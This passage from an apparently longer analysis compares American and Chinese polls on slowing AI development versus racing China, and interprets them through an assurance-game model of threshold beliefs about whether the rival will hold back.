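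Recent polls have mostly asked about priorities. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked how important it was for the United States to lead in AI. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey that asked how important it was for the government to compete with China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a poll that asked voters to weigh strict regulation against the American lead.

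Survey questions about international agreements have measured support for them, but a person can support a treaty and still expect China to break it. The AI Policy Institute found 55 percent in favour of international coordination and 26 percent against, but its question was about coordinating standards with allies. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a bipartisan majority for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

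The missing question would be particularly useful for interpreting CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a September 2026 YouGov survey of 2,051 adults. Americans in the survey wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both are easiest to achieve if China slows down too, but the article reports no question on whether Americans expect it to.

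## American polls that set caution against beating China

CBS News found Americans who said both that AI development should slow down and that the United States must develop AI faster than China, and their views are typical. Since 2024, several pollsters have found large majorities for careful development, while others have found large majorities who want the United States to lead. These results look contradictory mainly because the pollsters asked different questions.

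### Polls that force a choice

In late June 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans whether they preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans preferred the careful approach. TIME, which published the results, describes the institute as a non-profit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development.

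The careful option gave the example of preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so someone whose main worry was China could choose it too. In the same poll, 63 percent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14 percent disagreed.

The institute also asked what the United States should do with its advantage in AI. Half of voters wanted to use it to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Another 23 percent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China, and the remaining 27 percent chose neither. In the more popular option, the leading country imposes restraint on everyone else, and voters were not offered an option for mutual restraint.

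Daniel Colson, the institute's executive director, told TIME that voters find both stopping AI and giving industry free rein unacceptable, and want "some third way". That may be right, though respondents offered a moderate option and an extreme one will probably choose the moderate one.

Fox News (2025) had no such cause to promote and used a better sample. Interviewers questioned 1,001 registered voters, picked at random from a national voter file, between 12 and 15 December 2025, about three-quarters of them by telephone. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly directed the survey. Asked what should be the top priority for US policy on AI development, 80 percent chose careful development to address risks and effects within the United States, and 19 percent chose rapid advancement to keep "a global lead ahead of China and other nations". According to Fox News, majorities in every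 group favoured careful development. But the question did not say that careful development might slow America down, so voters could choose it and still assume that America would stay ahead.

The polling firm Gallup did ask people to weigh safety rules against speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80 percent of adults thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that weakened the rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness, so a sponsor's preference for caution is unlikely to explain the result. But the wording favored caution, because "maintain" suggests keeping rules that already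 exist, and data security is popular with people who have no view on advanced AI.

Change Research, another polling firm, came closest to stating the full trade-off. In April 2026, it asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI regulation that might let China overtake the US. Swartz, the firm's head of product, reports that a majority preferred the stricter rules, and that more Republicans supported than opposed them. A year earlier, a majority of 2,299 voters had favoured stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. In his article, Swartz doesn't name an outside client for either survey or give the size of the majorities, and the firm keeps the full tables in a data portal that requires registration. A majority of 52 percent, for example, would be a much weaker result than the four-to-one margin in the Fox News poll.

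### Polls that ask how much the lead matters

In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 members of its American Life Panel how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent answered 10, and 72 percent answered 6 or more. RAND also asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader. Thirty-eight percent answered 10, and again 72 percent answered 6 or more. RAND paid for the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

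RAND's headline finding, that a majority of Americans see the country's leadership in AI as "crucial", depends on which answers are counted. About 57 percent answered 8 or more out of 10, but only about 45 percent answered 9 or 10, close to the 43 percent who told Pew Research Center in 2026 that leading was extremely or very important. RAND also concludes that the public appears to consider winning the race a top national priority. The question can't support that conclusion because it didn't compare AI leadership with any other goal, and respondents might have rated many other goals just as highly.

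A September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked adults how important it was for the government to pursue each of several goals in AI policy. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten gave priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. According to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, about half considered promoting innovation extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China, which had the least support of the six goals in that report. In the same poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow.

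In RAND's analysis, people who were more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership, even after RAND adjusted for sex, education and age, but they were no more worried than others about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry about China comes from people's general view of the country rather than from fears about AI. If so, many of those who gave high scores were expressing dislike of a powerful rival, and had not necessarily worked out what it might do with better AI.

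The CBS News poll asked about speed rather than importance, and very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely. Wanting to slow down and wanting to develop AI faster than China can be compatible, because a country that is developing AI much faster than its rival can slow down and still be faster. But Pew Research Center found that more Americans think China is ahead than think their own country is. Some respondents may have agreed with two attractive statements without asking whether both were possible.

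### Why both results can be true

The Gallup poll gives the most direct evidence that the same people hold both views. Vigers and Lall report that 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 percent would keep the safety rules even if development slowed. Even if the 21 percent who didn't accept the first statement and the 20 percent who didn't accept the second were entirely different people, at least 59 percent accepted both. So most Americans want both leadership and caution, and most favor caution when a pollster makes them choose.

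How many Americans choose caution over beating China depends heavily on how the pollster describes the options. The Fox News question can be compared with the second question in the 2024 poll for America's New Majority Project, Newt Gingrich's initiative.

| | Fox News, December 2025 | America's New Majority Project, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What voters judged | The top priority for US policy on AI development | The greater risk to the safety of the American people |
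| Cautious answer | Careful development, to address risks and effects within the United States | Rapid AI development in the United States |
| Competitive answer | Rapid advancement, to keep a global lead over China and other nations | China becoming the world leader in AI |
| Stated cost of caution | None | China and the Chinese Communist Party could become the world leader |
| Result | 80% cautious, 19% competitive, 1% don't know | 36% cautious, 43% competitive, 22% don't know |

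The Fox News poll had voters choose between two good things, and few people are against being careful. Voters in the 2024 poll chose between two dangers, after reading that slowing down could cause one of them. Losing first place to the Chinese Communist Party also sounds worse than failing to "maintain a global lead", although the two could be the same event.

The two polls are 19 months apart, so opinion may also have changed. Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) came only three months after the Fox News poll, yet concern about light regulation led concern about strict rules by just 10 points, with 23 percent unsure. The larger number of undecided voters doesn't explain the gap. Among those who gave an opinion, the cautious share was 81 percent for Fox News, 57 percent for Napolitan News Service and 46 percent in the 2024 poll.

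Support for a policy can depend as much on the alternative offered as on how the policy is described. In its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21. Supporters and opponents of a pause could therefore both cite this poll. Neither question included an assumption about China.

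Bringing China into the question may also change which people favour caution. Fox News reports that in December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to choose care when the alternative was a lead over China. In May 2026, Fox News asked another sample whether AI regulation should prioritise protecting the public interest or promoting innovation. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 88 percent of the oldest voters chose protection, compared with 66 percent of the youngest. The overall result was 80 percent to 19 both times, but the age pattern reversed. Older Americans seem more cautious about AI in general, but more willing to set that caution aside when the alternative is falling behind China. This is only suggestive, because the questions differed in other ways too. It does fit the 2024 poll, in which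 older voters moved furthest towards speed after two questions about China.

### What the answers imply about the payoffs

In the assurance game, restraining alone (S) is worse than a mutual race (D). A voter who wants stricter rules even if China takes the lead appears to rank these outcomes the other way. If she would also hold back when China does, she doesn't need to trust China to support restraint.

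Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, seems to reason this way. In the Los Angeles Times report, she told the Associated Press that she could not understand why America had to do something just because China was doing it.

But Change Research asked voters about *potentially* losing the lead, and a person can accept a risk without being willing to accept the loss. Suppose China races, and that careful American development leaves the United States behind with probability c. Falling behind is worth 0 and a mutual race is worth 2, as in the first worked example. Developing carefully without falling behind is worth 3, since it avoids some of the danger of a race. Care is then at least as good as racing when

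3(1 − c) ≥ 2, which simplifies to c ≤ 1/3.

A voter who sees a 25 percent chance of falling behind would choose care (2.25 against 2), while one who sees a 50 percent chance would race (1.5 against 2), although both value every outcome the same. The majority for stricter rules may therefore include many people who would hate to lose to China but doubt that regulation would cause it. Pollsters could separate them from people who would accept losing by asking the question twice, once saying that stricter rules might let China take the lead and once saying that they would.

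These answers count against the view that the American public would favour racing whatever China did, but they don't show whether respondents expected China to hold back. Someone who chose caution might expect China to slow down as well, or might be one of the 74 percent who had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep an AI agreement.

Many supporters of caution at home also want to hold China back. Swartz reports that a majority in the March 2025 survey wanted both to maintain America's lead and to slow China's AI development. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware. These views are consistent, but they differ from the mutual restraint of the assurance game. An American who wants companies at home to be careful and China to be denied advanced chips is asking for a safe lead.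 A Chinese official would have little reason to see that policy as an offer to stop racing.

### The objection that the answers cost nothing

A sceptic will say that people can choose caution in a survey without having to live with a Chinese lead or give up a job or a faster-growing pension. One person's answer also has almost no effect on policy, so respondents have little reason to think hard about it. In the 2024 poll, two questions about China cut support for limits by 16 points. A real crisis, with presidents and generals warning of defeat, would presumably reduce support further.

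The objection has force, but it applies equally to the answers about beating China, because people give up nothing by telling an interviewer that American leadership is a 10 out of 10. RAND points out that the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults use TikTok. People can use a Chinese app and still fear Chinese leadership in AI, but their use of it suggests that the fear has little effect on much of what they do. That neither answer requires people to give anything up is a reason to distrust the size of both majorities, but it doesn't show which would shrink more if people did have to give something up.

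Wording experiments give some idea of how firm the cautious majority is. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. However, an advocacy group wrote all eight questions, and oversight is a milder policy than giving up a lead. In a survey of 2,000 adults, Caridi-Doyle, a RAND researcher, also found very strong support for monitoring the most powerful AI systems. It is therefore fairly certain that most Americans favor safety rules, but much less certain how much they would sacrifice for them.

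In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63 percent of respondents were extremely or very concerned about AI. It ranked eighth of ten issues, far behind inflation and high prices at 90 percent. A president who raced against the wishes of 80 percent of voters might therefore lose few votes if most of them were choosing based on the cost of living. But the public would probably not insist on speed if a president negotiated a slowdown.

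Pollsters could ask a more demanding question, such as whether respondents would still favour strict rules if China's military had better AI than America's for two years, or if the rules cost each household a stated sum. Some people would change their answer, and the number who did as the period or the sum grew would roughly measure how much worse they consider it to fall behind than to race. In the game's terms, this difference is D − S, which helps to determine the threshold belief.

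### Whether China's participation changes the answers

If many Americans have assurance preferences, support for a pause should be much higher when China joins it than when China refuses. A survey experiment could test this by telling one group that China has joined the pause and another that it has refused. No published American poll on AI development seems to have done this. The 2018 Brookings question, on whether the United States should develop AI for warfare if its adversaries do, is still the closest.

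Pollsters have asked about treaties and cooperation without varying which countries take part. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, found that 74 percent of Americans wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Support was down from 81 percent in 2024 and was similar among Republicans (75 percent) and Democrats (77 percent). The result does not show how many Americans would want their country to be bound by such a treaty if China stayed out.

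Americans agree less when asked about cooperation in general. In May 2026, Balara reports, 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, and six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently. "Other countries" could mean Britain or China. Gallup asked specifically about friendly countries, and Vigers and Lall report that 42 percent wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies, 19 percent with a few close allies, and 14 percent alone. People who chose a coalition may still want to race against China, since allies could do that together as easily as one country could alone.

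The missing experiment would let researchers estimate how common assurance preferences are. Suppose 70 percent supported a pause that China had joined and 40 percent supported one that China had refused. At least 30 percent of the public would then want a pause only if China joined. The share could not exceed 60 percent, since 40 percent would support a pause even without China. With 700 people in each group, the 30-point gap would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Asking each person both questions would give the exact share in the sample, although some people might adjust their second answer to look consistent with the first.

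## Polls on which country leads and which is trusted to regulate AI

How much Americans expect caution to set their country back depends partly on which country they think is ahead in AI, and two polls from mid-2026 gave opposite results on who leads. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), published by Politico on 15 June, reported that just over half of Americans still saw the United States as the dominant power in AI. The figures came from a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a London consultancy. A week later, Pew Research Center began asking 3,488 American adults which country was more advanced, and most of those who picked one picked China.

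| Answer | Public First | Pew Research Center, 22–28 June |
|---|---|---|
| United States ahead | 51% | 12% |
| China ahead | 24% | 36% |
| About equal | No figure reported | 18% |
| Don't know or not sure | 25% | 33% |

Wilkins reports the Public First figures in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*. The share putting the United States ahead differs by 39 points between the two polls, which is too much for sampling error to explain. If Public First divided its respondents evenly among the 15 countries, it questioned about 1,200 Americans, and the difference between the polls on any one answer would have a margin of error of about 3 points.

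### What could explain the gap

The most visible difference between the polls is in the answers they offered. Public First's three figures add up to 100, so its respondents apparently could not say that the countries were level. In the Pew poll, 18 percent said this. Without that option, many of them would have had to choose a country, and Americans may well favor their own when unsure.

But removing an answer should not make the remaining answers less popular. If this had been the only difference between the polls, at least 36 percent of Americans in the Public First poll should have chosen China, and only 24 percent did. The missing answer also can't fully explain why more people chose the United States. Even if everyone in Pew's "equally advanced" group had chosen the United States, along with the 8 percent by which Pew's unsure group is larger, the share choosing it would have risen only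 from 12 to 38 percent, 13 points below the Public First result. Those 13 points have to come from people who would have named China if Pew had asked them.

The samples may also differ. Pew Research Center used its American Trends Panel, a probability panel, but press accounts of the Public First poll don't describe how the firm recruited people. If it used an opt-in panel, it may have reached more people who are comfortable with technology. Pew's breakdown suggests that this would have made little difference. Among Americans who use chatbots, 16 percent put the United States ahead and 36 percent put China ahead, so a sample made up entirely of chatbot users would still have favoured China by 20 points. Republicans also named China more often than the United States, by 30 percent to 17 percent. Opt-in respondents may differ from other people in other ways, but those differences would have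 to be very large to reverse China's lead.

That leaves the wording as the most likely main cause, though it is also the hardest to check. Pew asked which country is "more advanced" in developing AI. Press accounts differ on what Public First asked. Chen (2026), in *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, describes the question as being about "AI capability and innovation", while Dahlkamp describes it as being about dominance. An American could believe both that Silicon Valley invents more and earns more from AI and that China's technology is more advanced. Public First also asked people about the AI models they use and trust. If those questions came first, respondents would already have been thinking of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are all American.

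Timing is a weaker explanation. Public First may have done its interviews well before June, but no event in the first half of 2026 would obviously have changed the minds of tens of millions of Americans about which country leads.

Comparing the two sets of results can't show how many of the 39 points each cause accounts for. A single survey experiment could, by randomly assigning people to four groups that each see one of two wordings, with or without an "equal" answer. Until then, the Pew figures deserve more weight, because Pew recruited people at random and let them say the countries were level. The figures still don't show that most Americans believe China is ahead, since 51 percent either thought the countries were level or weren't sure.

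### How other countries see the race

In 11 of the 15 countries Public First polled, more people said China was ahead than said the United States was. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. Going by the full list of countries in GZERO Media (2026), the 11 were Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Poland, Singapore and South Africa. Public First did not poll in China.

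In Mexico, 49 percent put China ahead and 36 percent the United States. The figures were 44 and 26 percent in Britain, where 30 percent named neither country, and 40 and 27 percent in both Canada and France. In Germany, 23 percent put the United States ahead. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a "clear majority" for China in each of the 11 countries, but China led without a majority in at least four of them.

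If Public First asked the same question everywhere, its wording can't explain why Americans and Canadians answered so differently. National loyalty might explain the difference, although Pew's respondents put China ahead despite it.

The ranking changed when Public First asked whose AI models people trusted. According to The Next Web, people trusted models from their own country most. Among foreign models, Japan's did best, with a net score of +22 (the share who trust them minus the share who distrust them). The United States was second with +16, and China was tenth with −8. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Outside the United States, 19 percent of people distrusted American models, but most of that group used one anyway.

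The question about models seems to be mostly about products, and more than three-quarters of respondents also said it was important to keep their data inside their own country. A person may refuse to give a Chinese chatbot private data and still think Beijing would keep a treaty. Pew's surveys are more useful for finding out what people think of the governments.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

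Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports how much people in 25 countries trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively in spring 2025. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports answers to the same question from 13,696 adults in 12 other places, surveyed between 8 February and 13 May 2026. Each figure below is the median across countries, so a small country counts as much as a large one.

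| Trusted to regulate AI effectively | 25 countries, 2025 | 12 other places, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 43% |

The two columns have no country in common, so the 16-point increase in trust in China and the steep drop in trust in the EU can't be used to tell whether opinion changed between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 group included nine EU members and Japan, where only 7 percent trusted China. The 2026 group was mostly middle-income: Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Pew Research Center says people in middle-income countries tend to view China more favourably.

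Only people in 12 places answered the 2026 question about trust in the three powers, and neither Americans nor Chinese were among them. Press reports have made the result look broader. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) presents it as part of a survey of 37 countries, and attributes the medians to seven middle-income countries. The wider survey did cover 37 places, but most of it concerned jobs, inequality and feelings about AI in daily life. According to Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), it combined 41,113 interviews in 35 countries with two surveys of Americans, the second of which was the June poll on who is ahead.

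Of the three, people trusted China most in five of the 12 places: Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. They trusted the United States most only in the Philippines. In half of the 12 places, though, people trusted their own country more than any of the three.

In 2025, only 13 percent of Americans trusted China to regulate AI effectively, and 76 percent did not. For their own country, the figures were 44 percent and 47 percent. These results help fill a gap in the 2024 poll for America's New Majority Project, in which voters judged China's trustworthiness but not Washington's. Americans distrust China far more than they distrust government in general. They trusted the EU (43 percent) about as much as their own country, so their distrust of China is not a general distrust of foreigners.

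### Why trust to regulate is a loose guide to expected restraint

A government can regulate AI effectively and still race its rivals to develop it. It might make companies label deepfakes, protect personal data and test chatbots before release, while paying the same companies to build the most powerful military systems they can. A respondent who thinks of regulation as domestic rules like these may trust China a great deal to regulate AI and still expect it never to slow down.

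The two ideas do overlap, because a government that can't control its own laboratories can't deliver the restraint it promises. An American's estimate of p, the probability that China would hold back, combines a judgment about whether its leaders would choose to do so with a judgment about whether they could make their laboratories obey. Suppose one American puts the first at 20 percent and the second at 90 percent. Her estimate of p is

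0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Another American puts China's willingness at 90 percent and its control at 20 percent, which also gives 0.18. If a poll asked whether they trust China to regulate AI effectively, the first American might well say yes and the second no, although both expect the same thing of China. Their answers would differ because the question is mostly about competence, while the threshold belief also requires willingness.

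Many respondents' trust in a country to regulate AI probably partly reflects whether they like the country and the technology. In Peru, 57 percent of people with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 percent of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey in 2025, the corresponding figures for the United States were 57 and 12 percent. People who were more excited than concerned about AI also tended to trust all the powers more, including those with very different rules. In Mexico, 56 percent of the excited trusted China, compared with 32 percent of the concerned.

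American answers fit this reading. Among Americans, 76 percent did not trust China to regulate AI, and in the 2024 poll 74 percent had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement. Competence at regulation is different from good faith in treaties, and because the answer scales differed, the near match may be a coincidence. Age differences also fit the reading. In 19 of the 25 countries in 2025, adults under 35 trusted China somewhat more than those over 50 did. In Spain, 54 percent of the younger group trusted China, compared with 21 percent of the older group. Young American voters were also the least distrustful of Chinese promises in 2024.

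### What Americans expect in the years ahead

Beliefs about the future could matter more to a race than beliefs about the present, because a government that expects to be overtaken has reason to hurry, or to negotiate while it is still strong. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, just 15 percent of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). Most people also told the same partners that such a lead was important.

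Semafor contrasts the 15 percent with 1965, when nearly half of Americans thought the United States was ahead of Russia in space. The comparison exaggerates the loss of confidence, because the 1965 figure was about who was ahead at the time and the new one is a ten-year forecast. Someone who thinks America leads now but doubts that anyone can predict AI in 2035 could fall outside the 15 percent. The other 85 percent also did not necessarily expect China to win.

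*What Americans Think About American Power Today*, by Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, asked about power and influence in general. YouGov surveyed 1,500 adults for the study between 24 November and 1 December 2025. Forty-seven percent thought China had already surpassed the United States or would within five years. Another 27 percent expected it to take longer, and 26 percent thought it would never happen. More respondents saw a Chinese advantage in technology (63 percent) than in any other field, including the economy (42 percent).

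That 63 percent is closer to Pew's result than to Public First's, and may help explain both. If Americans think of China as strong in technology generally, they would think of that reputation when asked which country is more advanced. But the Carnegie question was not about AI, and respondents could have been thinking of electric cars or high-speed trains.

Another finding from the same poll matters more for the assurance game. 54 percent of Americans thought their own lives would be unaffected if China gained more power than the United States, and about another 8 percent expected their lives to improve. Only 14 percent expected their lives to get much worse. Chivvis and colleagues infer that the public would not want to make major sacrifices to stay ahead. These respondents seem to give S, the payoff from being left behind, a fairly high value, which lowers their threshold belief.

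The inference needs some care because respondents judged their own lives rather than the country's safety. They disliked the prospect of China overtaking the United States even if they did not expect to suffer from it. They were also thinking of a gradual change in the balance of power, and few can have had in mind the very different prospect of a rival that alone possessed superintelligence.

In late November 2026, The Star's *More than 50% of Americans believe China is winning* (2026) reported on a study of American opinion data suggesting that Americans no longer assume their country will keep its edge. A majority for China would be far above Pew's 36 percent. Both results could be right if the study excluded people who were unsure, or if "winning" covered more than AI, as the Carnegie question did. In the Pew poll, 75 percent of those who named one country or the other named China (36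 out of 48), so excluding people who are undecided or see a tie can turn a minority into a large majority.

### Why being behind does not settle what to do

Officials who think the United States is ahead also use the race as an argument for speed. Dahlkamp reports that President Trump said in June 2026, "We are leading China by a lot." David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, warned the same month that an approval agency for AI could make the country lose the race. People who think China is ahead can argue for speed just as easily, on the grounds that the United States must catch up.

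The opposite conclusion is equally available. A country that is losing a race has a good deal to gain from an agreement that stops it. How much it gains depends on the agreement, and the threshold formula shows why. In the first worked example, with payoffs of 4 for mutual restraint (R), 3 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone, the threshold belief was two-thirds. Consider an American who thinks that China leads:

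- If the agreement freezes both countries where they are, it preserves China's lead. She might then value mutual restraint at only 3.5, and the threshold rises to 2/2.5, or 80 percent.
- If the agreement sets a ceiling on capability that China is about to reach and the United States is not, it holds back the leader and lets America catch up. She might value that at 5, and the threshold falls to 2/4, or 50 percent.

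If she estimates a 60 percent chance that China will comply, she would do better to race in the first case and hold back in the second, though her belief about who leads is the same in both.

People who agree on which country leads may also disagree about what the rival will do. An American who thinks China is ahead might expect it to slow down and look after safety because its lead gives it time, or to keep racing because no country gives up a lead it has worked for. Roussel and colleagues' model includes a case in which the leader pauses while the laggard races, so believing that China is ahead could lead an American both to expect Chinese restraint and to want the US to race.

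In the Pew poll, the groups most likely to name China as the leader in AI were less keen on the US leading. This is weak evidence that seeing China ahead does not make Americans keener to race.

| Group | China more advanced | US more advanced | Extremely or very important that the US leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 31% | 18% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 7% | 36% |
| Republicans and leaners | 30% | 17% | 54% |
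| Democrats and leaners | 43% | 9% | 34% |

The Carnegie poll has a similar pattern by age. Among adults under 30, 25 percent thought China already had more power and influence, compared with 12 percent of those 65 and over. Twenty-seven percent of the younger group expected their lives to get worse if China moved ahead, compared with 52 percent of the older group. In the Pew poll, 26 percent of the youngest adults considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 56 percent of the oldest.

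These comparisons between groups may not hold for individuals. Within each party, the people who name China as the leader may still be the most eager to catch up. Causation could also run the other way, if people who care about American leadership are reluctant to admit that the US has lost it. And people who care less about leading don't necessarily want an agreement.

Americans rate China's AI highly, and their views of the country are growing friendlier in some respects. In *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, a September report for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, Kafura (2026) reports that more than half of the public supports cooperation and engagement with China, including a growing number of Republicans. But engagement could mean trade or student visas, and the AI ratings come from a different poll, so these results can't show whether the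 people who think China leads in AI also want to negotiate with it.

Pew Research Center could narrow the question with its existing June data by checking whether respondents who named China as the leader rated AI leadership as more or less important than others in their party did. To learn whether people want to catch up or reach an agreement, pollsters would have to ask them, right after they say which country is ahead, whether the United States should speed up, offer China a joint slowdown, or carry on as it is.

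## What students at Tsinghua and Peking universities said

Pollsters have asked Americans about China far more often than they have asked Chinese people about the United States. In one of the few surveys of the second kind, two researchers affiliated with Peking University questioned 1,028 students there and at Tsinghua University from 18 to 20 April 2024. The results appeared in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024), published in *China Brief*, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank.

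The two universities are the most prestigious in China, and many of their graduates become influential. Xi Jinping, for example, studied at Tsinghua. But few of these students will reach senior posts within the next twenty years, so their views are poor evidence of how China would behave in a race this decade. The main exception is students who go straight from university to AI companies.

### How Corvino and Li found the students

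Corvino and Li recruited students through the "Treehole" platforms, online forums that only current students of each university can use. They collected 518 valid responses from Tsinghua and 510 from Peking University. Each student received a random payment of 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80) through WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app. Paying through WeChat accounts made it hard for bots to take part, or for anyone to answer twice from one account. Students also had to name their university, and Corvino and Li used internet addresses to screen out people from elsewhere.

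These checks make it likely that the respondents were real students, but they don't show whether those students were typical. Corvino and Li did not weight the answers because the sample was 60 percent male, which matched their estimate for the two universities. Neither university publishes the figure, so they estimated it from departmental announcements and other indirect sources. Even if the estimate is right, the sample could still contain too many students who are keen on AI.

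### What the students thought of AI and its risks

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 25.68% | 60.7% | 13.62% |
| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35.16% | 43.29% | 21% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.03% | 8.65% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.32% | 63.71% | 18.97% |
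| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7.49% | 12.46% |

These figures come from the body of the article. Its opening summary gives 85.3 percent as 31 percent and 60.7 percent as 7 percent, apparently because digits were dropped, and it swaps the two universities' sample sizes. Someone quoting the summary could report that hardly any students thought cooperation was necessary, when most did.

The students saw little danger to humanity from AI, ranking misaligned AI last among the possible causes of human extinction that Corvino and Li listed, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. When they ranked the risks of AI, the most common first choice was surveillance or loss of privacy (26.64 percent), followed by existential risk. Existential risk could come second even if the students thought it small, because a ranking question makes people put something near the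 top even when they consider every risk on the list small.

The students' strong support for regulation doesn't show that they wanted China to hold back, since a country can regulate AI at home and still race its rivals to develop it.

### What the cooperation question measures

Corvino and Li found that 60.7 percent of students thought AI would not be safe without US-China cooperation, but their question didn't measure whether students expected the United States to cooperate. The 60.7 percent could include students who expect Washington to sign an agreement and keep it, as well as students who expect it to race and therefore think AI will be dangerous.

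The answer therefore bears on the payoffs of the assurance game, and through them on the threshold belief. In the first worked example, the threshold was two-thirds. Suppose a student believes that every outcome without cooperation carries an extra danger worth 1 point. Mutual restraint is still worth 4, but racing alone, a mutual race and restraining alone fall from 3, 2 and 0 to 2, 1 and −1, and the threshold becomes

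p* = (1 − (−1)) / ((4 − 2) + (1 − (−1))) = 2/4 = 1/2.

This student would want China to hold back if they thought the United States was at least 50 percent likely to do the same. A student who puts that likelihood at 70 percent would favour restraint, and one who puts it at 20 percent would favour racing, even though both consider cooperation essential. Beliefs like the second student's could sustain a race, but the survey can't show how many students held them.

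Corvino and Li could have asked the students one more question: "If China slowed its development of the most powerful AI systems, how likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that the United States would slow down too?" Each answer would have been that student's estimate of p. Comparing these estimates with the answers about cooperation would have shown how many students thought cooperation was necessary but didn't expect the United States to slow down too.

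In their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans whether the two countries *can* cooperate on AI safety, but not whether they *need* to, which is what Corvino and Li asked. Neither pair asked what one country would do if the other went first.

The student question can also be read in several ways. "Cooperation" could mean shared safety standards, a joint slowdown, or an end to American limits on selling advanced chips to China. The usual Chinese word for "safely", *anquan*, covers both safety and security. A student who expects AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments do would also have disagreed with the statement.

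Most students who thought AI would be unsafe without cooperation did not agree that it could threaten the human race. They made up at least 43 percent of the whole sample, since only 17.32 percent agreed that it could. They may have been worried about surveillance, misinformation or war instead. This matters for the payoffs, because a country has less reason to give up a lead to avoid misinformation than to avoid extinction.

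The 60.7 percent is more credible because students had to disagree with a statement to call cooperation necessary. A habit of agreeing with most survey statements would therefore have lowered the figure. The same habit would have raised the figure for regulation, where the popular answer was to agree.

### Why a student might oppose a worldwide pause

The pause question matches the structure of the game more closely. A worldwide pause would include the United States, so a student who took the question literally did not have to worry about America racing ahead while China waited. Even so, more students opposed the pause than supported it. If the opponents meant that they preferred everyone developing AI to everyone pausing, they did not have assurance preferences, and expecting the United States to cooperate would not have changed their minds.

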